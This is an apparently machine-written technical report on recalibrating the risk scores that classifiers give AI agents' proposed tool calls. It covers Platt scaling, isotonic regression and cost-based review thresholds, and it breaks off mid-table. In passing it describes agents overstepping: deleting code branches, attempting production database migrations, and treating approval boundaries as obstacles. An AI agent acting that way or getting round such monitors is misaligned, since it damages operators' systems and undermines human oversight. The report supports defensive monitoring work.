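# Recalibrating language-model risk scores, and whether thresholds carry over to new domains and model versions

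## What is a language model's risk score, and what does a threshold on it decide?

A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 that a model assigns to a proposed action, with higher numbers for riskier actions. Developers use these scores to supervise AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and change records through software tools. The agent proposes an action as a tool call (the name of a tool plus its arguments), a scorer rates the call, and a rule then lets it run or holds it back. The simplest rule is to stop or review every action that scores above a set number, called a threshold.

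The scorer is normally a separate model, or at least a separate call to one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that the scorer is kept separate because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

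We use one invented example throughout. An operations agent manages a company's servers and proposes 10,000 tool calls a month, such as restarts, configuration changes, deletions of old backups, and database migrations. A scorer rates each one from 0 to 1. The company later records each action's outcome as 1 if it was harmful and 0 if not, and we assume for now that it can do so even for actions it stopped. Of the 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. This kind of harm is realistic, since Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that attempted migrations against a production database.

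### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to get a risk score is to ask the model to write a number, but the score can also be computed from the model's internal probabilities. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on labelled tool calls assigns a probability to each of two labels, low risk and high risk, and the risk score is the high-risk probability divided by the sum of both. If the model gives "high risk" a probability of 0.03 and "low risk" 0.27, the score is 0.03/0.30 = 0.10. This score is the probability of a label rather than of harm, and training on labelled calls ties it to the frequency of harm only as far as new calls resemble the training data.

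Some risk ratings combine likelihood with severity, so they are not probabilities. The rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) rates an agent's tool calls from 3 (almost no chance of a risky outcome) down to 0, and it gives a 1 both to calls that "likely" led to mild harm and to calls that "possibly" led to severe harm. Rescaling these ratings cannot separate likelihood from severity. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a design for deciding how much scrutiny each tool call deserves, estimates the probability that a call fails separately from the damage if it does. This report also keeps the two separate, and uses "risk score" to mean likelihood alone.

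### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two largely independent ways. It ranks well if harmful actions tend to get higher scores than harmless ones. It is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the actions scored 0.2 turn out to be harmful.

To see how people measure this, suppose two harmful actions scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scored 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

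AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank harmful actions above harmless ones. It is the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Here, the harmful action scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores with no information give an AUROC of 0.5.

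The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better. For the five actions it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01)/5 = 0.156. It depends on both ranking and calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It is the average gap between the mean score and the share of harmful actions in bins of similarly scored actions, weighted by bin size. With a split at 0.5, the upper bin has a mean score of 0.75 and half its actions are harmful, a gap of 0.25. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.23 and one in three of its actions is harmful, a gap of 0.10. ECE is 2/5 × 0.25 + 3/5 × 0.10 = 0.16.

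*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out two well-known weaknesses of ECE. First, it depends on how the scores are binned. The same five scores have an ECE of 0.04 with a single bin and 0.32 with one bin per action. Second, a scorer can reach an ECE of zero by giving every case the base rate. A constant score of 0.4 for all five actions has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so it is useless for telling the actions apart. The Brier score does reflect this loss, worsening from 0.156 to 0.24.

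AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.83 while the Brier score worsens to 0.209. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. In its data, eight small open models rated the probability that an answer to a test question, coding task or summarisation task was correct, with an AUROC of 0.611 and an ECE of 0.393. A one-number correction fitted to 16 labelled cases from the relevant domain cut ECE to 0.254, but AUROC stayed at 0.611, a poor value that no correction of this kind can improve. The models rated answers rather than agent actions, but the proof applies to both.

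Better ranking requires a better scorer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer to the operations setting because it tests agents that rate their own chance of success partway through a task. In a simulated web shop, an untrained agent's ratings had an AUROC of 0.518, barely above chance, and an ECE of 0.452. Training with a reward for ranking raised the AUROC to 0.728 and lowered the ECE to 0.185. However, this training changed the model itself, which a user of a hosted scorer usually cannot do.

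Now for a month of the operations agent. Its scorer, like many models that write their ratings out, uses only a few values.

| Raw score | Actions | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 34 | 34% |

The scores rank actions well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but they are poorly calibrated, since actions scored 0.40 are harmful 4% of the time. Replacing each raw score with the share in the last column would be a crude form of recalibration. The standard ways to fit a recalibration map are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

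The Brier score is hard to interpret at a base rate this low. The raw scores get 0.036. A constant score of 0.01 gets 0.0099, which looks far better, even though it rates a restart and a deleted database as equally risky. The recalibrated scores get 0.0087, only slightly better than the constant. Most of the remaining error is scatter in the outcomes that no recalibration map can remove. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result from a computer simulation of agent actions, in which recalibration cut ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%.

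### A threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs the company 1 unit, a harmful action let through costs 50, and review stops every harmful action.

| | Action harmless | Action harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | 0 | 50 |
| Review | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that a given action is harmful. Letting the action through has an expected loss of 50p, and reviewing it has a loss of 1 whatever the outcome. Review has the lower expected loss when 50p > 1, that is, when p exceeds 1/50 = 0.02.

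This is a case of a general rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for choosing between two options with known costs. Under this rule, it can be right to act on the less probable possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns about a bookkeeping mistake that is easy to make here, which is to enter a cost of 0 for reviewing a harmful action because review was the correct decision. The review takes the same amount of the reviewer's time whether or not the action is harmful, so the cost should be the same in both cases. Entering 0 moves the threshold to 1/51, which is harmless in this example but matters more when the cost of review is high.

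The rule needs p, a real probability. If the company applies the 0.02 threshold to the raw scores, it reviews all 10,000 actions, at a cost of 10,000. With no scorer and no reviews, it would have lost 100 × 50 = 5,000. The scorer ranks actions well and the threshold was derived correctly, but the company's costs double because the threshold and the scores are on different scales. Applied to the recalibrated scores, the same threshold selects the 1,000 actions in the last two rows of the first table. Reviews then cost 1,000 and the 30 harmful actions left unreviewed cost 1,500, for a total of 2,500. If the scores were too low instead, harmful actions would pass without review.

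Alternatively, for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan recommends leaving the scores unchanged and finding by experiment the raw cut-off that gives the same decisions as the true cut-off would on calibrated scores. The company still needs outcome data to do this. In the example, any raw cut-off between 0.20 and 0.40 works, such as 0.3.

There is little evidence on how much this matters for agents in practice. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, using raw scores instead of recalibrated ones raised the share of task runs with a serious harmful side effect by 1.20 percentage points, from 7.02%. It also raised the share of runs with no failed action by 0.82 percentage points. No language model produced the scores, and the simulation assumed how well each kind of review works.

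That last assumption is doubtful in the running example too. If review catches only a fraction q of harmful actions, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 1/(50q). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. With q = 0.136, the threshold rises from 0.02 to about 0.15, and only the 100 actions with a raw score of 0.90 are worth reviewing. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped about 5%, which would put the threshold at 0.4. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own systems, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a low threshold sends more prompts to reviewers, which may reduce q.

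Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a read-only search and an irreversible transfer that are equally likely to be wrong. If a review counts as 1 unit of loss, a mistake that counts as 5,000 units justifies review once its probability reaches 0.0002, while a mistake that counts as 2 units justifies it only at 0.5. In the running example, every mistake counts as 50 units.

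One could instead tell the scorer how bad each kind of error is and ask it to decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on exam questions with rising penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence held steady, as it should, but they did not abstain more often as the penalties rose. They were judging their own answers, so the result applies to scorers only by analogy, but it is a reason to weigh the errors outside the model, by setting a threshold on its score.

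### Other ways of setting a threshold

Many teams have no agreed cost for a harmful action and fix something else. They may cap the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions stopped) or the miss rate (the share of harmful actions let through), or start from the number of reviews that staff can handle. A further option is to pick whatever threshold gives the best F1 on a validation set, a batch of labelled cases held aside for such choices. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of stopped actions that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful actions that were stopped. For the month above, with perfect review:

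| Rule | Raw cut-off | Reviews | Harmful let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm above 0.02 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30 | 2,500 |
| False-alarm rate at most 1% | 0.5 | 100 | 66 | 3,400 |
| Miss rate at most 10% | 0.1 | 4,000 | 6 | 4,300 |
| Budget of 100 reviews | 0.5 | 100 | 66 | 3,400 |
| Best F1 | 0.5 | 100 | 66 | 3,400 |
| No review | none | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |

F1 does not account for a miss costing 50 times as much as a review, so the cut-off that maximizes it lets two thirds of the harm through. A cut-off of 0.5 is also the default in much software, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that it is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. If the scores were true probabilities, a cut-off of 0.5 would suit a company for which a harmful action costs only twice as much as a review.

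Working systems mix these rules. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its classifier for a low miss rate by instructing it to err on the side of blocking. That stage missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A second, slower stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, and together the two stages missed 17% of the real cases and flagged 0.4% of the ordinary calls. At OpenAI, review load is the more visible concern. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions reported by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied 7. An early version of that reviewer approved an action only if its risk score was below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, a note on a change to the Codex code.

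A validation set does not always show which threshold to use. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) rated agents' tool plans with a logistic regression, not a language model, alongside fixed safety rules. The validation set favoured thresholds of 0.30 for blocking and 0.10 for asking the user, but the defaults of 0.75 and 0.70 gave the same F1 on the test set because the fixed rules did most of the detecting. *Trust No Tool* chose its threshold on training data, to reject malicious calls while still letting benign ones run. It calls this step calibration, a common use of the word that does not refer to matching scores to frequencies.

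### What can change afterwards

Every cut-off in the table comes from one month of one agent's actions, rated by one scorer. The company may later move the agent from web servers to the billing database (a change of domain), give it a new tool (such as one that deletes cloud storage), replace it with a newer model, or replace the scorer. Changing the domain, tools or agent can alter the mix of actions (covariate shift), the base rate (label shift), or the chance of harm at a given score (conditional shift).

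A model upgrade can change the agent or the scorer, but only a new scorer changes the score of a given action. With a new agent, a particular deletion still scores 0.40, but there may be more deletions, or worse ones may get the same score. With a new scorer, the same deletion may score 0.25 and fall below the cut-off of 0.3. Re-scoring last month's actions would immediately show the effect of a new scorer, but not of a new agent.

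Researchers have studied each event separately, though with ratings of text rather than actions. Afrin and Shihab kept their eight scoring models the same and changed the model that wrote the answers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept a pool of machine-learning research proposals the same and changed the scorer. Moving from version 3.5 to 3.6 of the open model Qwen made the scores more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation.

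The two events can also happen together. The Codex reviewer in *Add guardian approval MVP* uses GPT-5.4 if the provider offers it, and otherwise uses whatever model the agent is running. In the second case, a user who upgrades the agent's model also replaces the scorer.

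## How are Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted to observed outcomes?

A recalibration map converts a raw score into a probability of harm. To fit one, the company needs a list of past actions with the raw score and outcome of each. It chooses a family of functions and finds the member that best matches the outcomes, without changing the scorer. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Isotonic regression fits a function that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the raw score rises.

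### Platt scaling

John Platt introduced the method in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (1999). A support vector machine is a classifier whose raw output can be any number, positive or negative. Platt passed that output through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A language model's risk score already lies between 0 and 1, so the usual version first converts it to log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)):

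p = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.9 has 2.20, and a score of 0.1 has −2.20. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by the slope a and adds the intercept b. With a = 1 and b = 0, the scores do not change. A slope between 0 and 1 pulls extreme scores towards 0.5, and a negative intercept lowers every score.

Suppose the company ran a pilot of its operations agent before the month described above, and that fitting the curve to the pilot's outcomes gave a = 0.8 and b = −2. A raw score of 0.9 then becomes:

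σ(0.8 × 2.20 − 2) = σ(−0.24) = 0.44

The map also runs backwards, which shows where a probability threshold falls on the raw scale. The threshold of 0.02 from the cost calculation has log-odds of −3.89, so the raw threshold is:

σ((−3.89 + 2)/0.8) = σ(−2.36) = 0.086

Under the pilot map, then, the company should review every action with a raw score above 0.086.

Platt scaling chooses a and b to minimise the average log loss over all the labelled actions. If the map gives an action a probability p of being harmful, the loss is −ln(p) when the action proves harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it proves harmless, so confident mistakes add the most loss. A harmless action with a raw score of 0.9 has a loss of 2.30. After the pilot map lowers the score to 0.44, the loss falls to 0.58. Any logistic regression routine can find a and b, with the log-odds as its only input.

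Fitting the curve to the month in the earlier table gives a = 1.17 and b = −3.06.

| Raw score | Share harmful | Pilot map | Map fitted to the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 34% | 44% | 38% |

The raw scores have an average log loss of 0.166 on this month, the pilot map 0.054 and the new map 0.041. Over the 10,000 actions, the pilot map's probabilities add up to 328 harmful ones, but only 100 were harmful. The new map's probabilities add up to 100, because a fitted intercept always makes the totals agree. They still differ from the shares in individual groups (for instance, 2.8% predicted against 4% observed), since two fitted numbers cannot match four shares exactly. The 0.02 threshold now falls at a raw score of 0.33, between the 0.20 and 0.40 groups, so the company reviews 1,000 actions instead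 of the 4,000 the pilot map would have selected.

Platt made one adjustment that many descriptions leave out. Suppose that in a small sample every harmful action happens to score higher than every harmless one. Log loss then keeps falling as the slope grows, and the fit ends in a cliff, with a probability of 0 on one side and 1 on the other. To prevent this, Platt replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless actions in the sample, the targets are:

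- (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a harmful action
- 1/(N₋ + 2) for a harmless one

These values are 0.990 and 0.0001 for the month above and hardly change the fit, but with five harmful and five harmless actions they are 0.86 and 0.14 and change it considerably.

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the standard remedy is to clip them to a limit just inside the range. Under the pilot map, a raw score of 1 becomes 0.84 if the company clips it to 0.99, but 0.9999 if it clips it to 0.999999. A limit very close to 0 or 1 also gives actions scored 0 or 1 a strong influence on the slope, since 0.999999 has log-odds of 13.8, compared with 2.2 for a score of 0.9. If the scorer writes two decimals, a 1.00 could stand for anything from 0.995 up, so 0.995 is a sensible limit. The company must use the same limit when fitting and applying the map.

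### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that the true relation between score and harm follows a sigmoid curve. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming Classifier Scores into Accurate Multiclass Probability Estimates*, proposed requiring only that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. Among the maps that meet this requirement, isotonic regression picks the one with the smallest total squared difference from the observed outcomes.

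The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds that map exactly. It sorts the actions by raw score and initially sets each one's probability to its own outcome. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives both their average. It repeats this until the values never fall as the score rises.

Suppose ten actions, sorted by increasing score, have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first violation is the third action (1) followed by the fourth (0), and merging them gives a block with value 1/2. The fifth action (0) is lower than that, so it joins the block, whose value falls to 1/3. The sixth (1) and seventh (0) merge into a block with value 1/2. Nothing else is out of order.

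| Raw score | Outcome | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

The last column comes from Platt scaling with the softened targets, which gives a slope of 0.65. Using the unsoftened outcomes of 0 and 1 would give a slope of 1.1 and reduce the lowest probability from 0.15 to 0.05.

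Isotonic regression gives the first two actions a probability of 0 and the last three a probability of 1, but ten outcomes are too few to justify either. Even if actions like the first two were harmful half the time, both would turn out harmless in one sample out of four. A probability of 0 is also dangerous in use, because it implies that a review is never worthwhile, however severe the harm would be. If such an action turned out to be harmful, the log loss would be infinite. Clipping the output or adding one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless case to each block prevents these extreme probabilities, but neither step is part of the plain algorithm.

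The map also creates ties. Actions with raw scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 all map to 1/3, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. AUROC on the original ten actions rises from 0.84 to 0.90 because the algorithm merged only pairs that were in the wrong order. This improvement doesn't carry over to new actions, where merging usually makes the ranking slightly worse.

When several actions share a raw score, isotonic regression should start from their average outcome, since otherwise the result depends on the arbitrary order in which the tied actions are listed. The company's month has only four distinct raw scores, and the share of harmful actions already rises from each score to the next, so isotonic regression merges nothing and returns the observed shares. For a raw score that did not occur in the sample, such as 0.30, scikit-learn draws a straight line between the neighbouring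 points, which here gives 2.4%.

### Maps with fewer or more fitted numbers

Other maps differ mainly in how many numbers the outcomes have to determine.

| Map | Fitted numbers | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Fewest |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Few |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Somewhat more |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | Enough in every bin |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step, with the steps set by the data | Most |

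Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a score s by a single number T, so that p = σ(logit(s)/T). A T above 1 makes every score less extreme. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommended the method for neural networks that classify images or text and whose predicted probabilities are too extreme. Fitting one number takes very little data, and Afrin and Shihab fitted their one-number correction to 16 labelled cases.

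Temperature scaling is a poor choice for the company, however, because it has no intercept. A raw score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and any higher score stays above 0.5. For the month in the table, the best fit is T = 0.38, which lowers the many low scores but raises the raw score of 0.90 to 0.997, even though only 34% of the actions with that score were harmful. Risk scores for rare events usually need a downward shift, which requires an intercept.

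A single fitted parameter can be enough when scores only need to be made less extreme. *SIRF* (2026) describes a language model that labels risky online content, and uses the probability of the model's first output token to estimate how likely the label is to be right. Platt scaling, fitted on 500 cases and tested on another 500, cut ECE from 0.176 to 0.029. Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, gave similar results.

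Beta calibration, from Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

p = σ(a · ln(s) − b · ln(1 − s) + c)

When a and b are equal, the map is Platt scaling on the log-odds. When they differ, it can correct low scores more strongly than high scores, or the reverse. That could suit a scorer whose low ratings are reliable but whose high ratings are mostly false alarms.

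Histogram binning divides the score range into fixed bins and replaces each score with the share of harmful cases in its bin. It doesn't assume that this share rises with the score, or follows any other shape. However, each estimate uses only the cases in its own bin. In a bin with 50 labelled actions, half of them harmful, the standard error of the share is 7 percentage points. Isotonic regression uses the data more efficiently because it merges neighbouring cases wherever the share of harmful cases would otherwise fall as the score rises, but the lowest or highest step of the fitted function may still be based on only two or three actions. The number of outcomes needed depends mostly on how many of them are harmful, which a later section covers.

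### What coarse scores do to each map

The company's scorer uses only four values, and real models can be nearly as coarse. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a small open model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a given passage, and rated its confidence in each answer. Its ratings took only 8 distinct values, or 13 when a separate call to the same model judged the answers. Larger models use more values but are still coarse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,056 written probabilities from each of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model.

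If a scorer gives every action either 0.8 or 0.9, and 8% of the first group and 15% of the second prove harmful, then Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning with a bin for each value all return exactly 8% and 15%. Platt scaling can do this because it fits two parameters, which is enough to match two points. Temperature scaling can't, because it cannot take either score below 0.5. With more than two values, Platt scaling can only approximate the shares, as it did in the company's month, while isotonic regression can match every share as long as the shares rise with the score.

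Coarse scores therefore make isotonic regression safer in one respect. The fitted map can have no more steps than there are distinct scores, so most steps average over many actions. Rarely used scores are the exception. If only three actions in the fitting data scored 0.95 and all three were harmful, the map will assign a 100% probability of harm to every future action that scores 0.95.

The two methods give different results when the share of harmful actions falls as the score rises. Suppose that 48 of 400 actions scored 0.8 are harmful (12%), and 60 of 600 scored 0.9 (10%). Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a risk of 10.8%. Platt scaling fits a slope of −0.25, so it gives an action scored 0.9 a lower risk than one scored 0.8. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a company that finds a negative slope should suspect a problem with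 the sample or the scorer before it uses the map.

With histogram binning, if one bin ends at 0.9 and the next begins there, a software convention determines which bin receives the hundreds of actions scored exactly 0.9. Bins designed to hold equal numbers of cases do not solve this problem when 40% of all cases share one score.

No map can separate actions that have the same raw score, and a coarse scorer can look well calibrated all the same. The Brier score splits into three parts, which make this visible. Reliability is the squared version of the calibration error, resolution measures how far the observed shares at different scores differ from the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate:

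Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The self-ratings in Alves and Vermeersch had an ECE of only 0.07, but their resolution was 0.012. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was correct. It gave finely graded scores with a worse ECE of 0.22 but a much better resolution of 0.064. Both had a Brier score of roughly 0.16. A perfect recalibration map would remove the reliability term. By the reported figures, this would lower the classifier's Brier score to a little under 0.10, but that of the self-ratings only to about 0.15. The classifier's scores are therefore better suited to recalibration, although their raw calibration is worse. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted scorer do not have.

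### Keeping fitting and testing apart

A recalibration map looks better calibrated on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. This is clearest with isotonic regression, which sets the probability for each block of cases to the share in which the outcome occurred. Its calibration error on the fitting cases is therefore zero, however good or bad the original scores are.

Setting some cases aside for testing solves the problem but leaves fewer labels for fitting the map. Cross-fitting uses every case for both fitting and testing. The company could divide its labelled actions into five groups, fit a map on four of them and apply it to the fifth, repeating this until each group has been held out once. Every action then has a probability from a map fitted without its outcome, and the company can compute ECE and the Brier score on all of them. It then fits a final map on all the data for actual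 use.

If the scorer was itself trained on the company's records, the calibration map should be fitted to scores for cases left out of that training. The scorer is more accurate on its training cases than on new ones, so a map fitted to those scores would treat them as more reliable than they are for new cases. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), an economics paper on an AI hiring platform, uses this approach with random forests (averages of many decision trees) rather than language models, to predict whether a firm will keep a worker. It divides the cases into five groups, predicts the outcomes in each group with a forest trained on the other four, and fits Platt scaling only to those predictions. Across ten groups of similar predictions, the average gap between predicted and actual retention fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, and by similar amounts at two others.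 The remaining gaps show that Platt scaling's two fitted numbers are not always enough to correct the scores fully.

The groups should also keep related cases together. One agent task may produce twenty nearly identical deletions, and if some of them are used to fit the map and others to test it, the test is too easy. *Knowing the Store* (2026) studies agents' memory systems, where a model scores whether the stored information covers a question. It avoids this problem by holding out all the questions about one invented persona at a time.

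That study is also closer to the company's position than most, because only 35 of its 588 hard questions were covered, a base rate of 5.95%. Isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.174 to 0.015, and a logistic map lowered it to 0.003. The smoother logistic curve's better result is unsurprising with only 35 positive cases. However, the Brier score was only a little better than that of a forecast that gives every question the base rate (0.0519 against 0.0560).

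### Results on scores from models and agents

Hossain and colleagues made the comparison closest to agent supervision. Their logistic regression scores an agent's tool plans from nine features, such as a plan's length, its estimated cost, and whether any step is irreversible or deletes data. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 60 plans and tested both on 128.

| Map | ECE | Brier score |
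|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Hossain and colleagues chose Platt scaling partly for the good reason that it is more stable with so few cases. They also write that it has the lowest ECE. Their own table contradicts this, but a difference of 0.001 on 128 plans is too small to matter. The data have larger problems. The paper reports 428 plans, but its split of 300 for training, 63 for validation and 128 for testing adds up to 491. Either a number is wrong or some plans appear in more than one part, which would make the test unfair. All the plans also come from nine templates, so the test plans closely resemble those used for fitting.

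The reported Brier score of 0.041 also conflicts with the threshold results. One test used the recalibrated score alone, without the monitor's fixed safety rules, at a stated threshold of 0.70. It caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans, so the other 64 must have scored below 0.70. Each of those adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the total squared error, so they alone would bring the Brier score to at least 0.045. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or they come from different versions of the scorer.

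The full monitor uses the score more narrowly. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it if the score is 0.75 or more and otherwise asks the user for confirmation. This moved 35 test plans from confirmation to blocking, correctly in every case, and raised the share of plans that received the correct one of four possible responses from 36.7% to 64.1%. (The paper elsewhere gives 66.7% for the same thresholds.) The same pair of thresholds performed best under all 25 tested combinations of penalties for missed harm and needless intervention, again because of the fixed rules. NEXUS shows that a recalibrated score can help choose between responses, but it is weak evidence for preferring one calibration map to another.

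*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods more broadly, on a different kind of score. Panels of language models answered questions from five test sets, and the winning answer's share of the votes was used as the confidence that it was correct. Averaged over the test sets, ECE was 18.0% for raw vote shares, 8.2% after Platt scaling and 7.7% after isotonic regression. A hybrid that fits a smooth curve and then bins its output reached 7.0%. Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling on two of the five sets and worse on three, so the choice between them mattered far less than recalibrating at all. Platt scaling left AUROC at 72.8%, while isotonic regression lowered it slightly to 71.7% because it merges neighbouring scores into steps, which loses some of the ranking on new cases.

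Igoe and colleagues used larger samples to test whether models can judge biological hypotheses. A model read the results of up to 16 related experiments and gave the probability that a further experiment would support the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers fitted a separate Platt map for each of three fields of biology, using 2,000 cases per field and two-way cross-fitting.

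| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, after Platt scaling | AUROC, raw | AUROC, after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

Before recalibration, both of the large general models did worse than the constant answer, even though they ranked hypotheses fairly well. Platt scaling almost entirely fixed this. For Claude Opus 5, the reliability term fell from 0.079 to 0.002, while resolution stayed at about 0.05. Ranking did not improve, and AUROC changed slightly only because the two halves of the data had slightly different maps. The small model, which the researchers trained on 96,000 such cases, kept its lead because it ranked better. These are forecasts about experiments with a base rate of 50%, so the size of the gain is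 weak evidence about agent actions with a base rate of 1%, but ranking would not improve there either. The researchers add that the method needs labelled outcomes from the field where it will be used, and may fail if conditions there change.

Isotonic regression can also map one rating scale onto another. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three language models scored diagnoses of hospital patients in South Africa from 1 to 5 on accuracy, reasoning, safety and the quality of the alternatives considered. Panels of specialists had scored 330 of the same diagnoses and gave scores about one point higher. For each juror and each type of score, the researchers fitted a separate isotonic map from the juror's scores to the pan 'scores, so the fitted values are expected panel scores, not probabilities.

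The maps removed the average difference but also narrowed the gap between the best and worst average scores from 29% to 13%. On one composite measure, the top model rose from 3.35 to 4.01, while the hospital's routine diagnoses rose from 2.50 to 3.57. Bassett and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the scale's ceiling, since every score rose and none could exceed 5. Imperfect agreement between the jury and the panel probably contributes too. The map replaces each jury score with the average panel score for cases with that score, and when the two agree only loosely, those averages lie closer together than the jury scores do. Likewise, if a risk scorer predicts harm only loosely, its recalibrated probabilities will cluster around the base rate.

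Compression changes how many scores fall below any fixed cut-off. The researchers counted a diagnosis as a severe safety risk if its raw score was below 2, and between 10% and 18% of each model's diagnoses met that definition. They raised the cut-off to 2.5 for the recalibrated scores, but the share still dropped to 2% or less for every model. They estimate that the new cut-off corresponds to about 1.5 on the raw scale, which makes it a stricter definition of severe risk, so the lower counts do not mean that the diagnoses were safer.

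## Does recalibration change which actions are stopped?

Platt scaling makes no new decisions possible for a rule that compares one score with one threshold. It keeps the scores in the same order, so for any threshold on the recalibrated score, some threshold on the raw score stops the same actions. The decisions do change if the company recalibrates the scores and forgets to move the threshold.

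### Why the order decides

A map T is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gets a higher recalibrated score. Platt scaling has this property whenever its slope is positive. For an action with raw score s, and any raw threshold t, it follows that:

T(s) > T(t) exactly when s > t

A company that stopped actions scoring above t can therefore stop the same actions after recalibration by moving the threshold to T(t). Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration Is Not Control* that the same holds for several thresholds, such as one for asking the user and a higher one for blocking, as long as the responses stay in the same order.

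The operations agent's month has only four distinct raw scores, so a threshold can produce only five different results.

| Actions stopped | Raw threshold | After the pilot map | After the map fitted to the month | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | below 0.05 | below 1.3% | below 0.1% | 10,000 |
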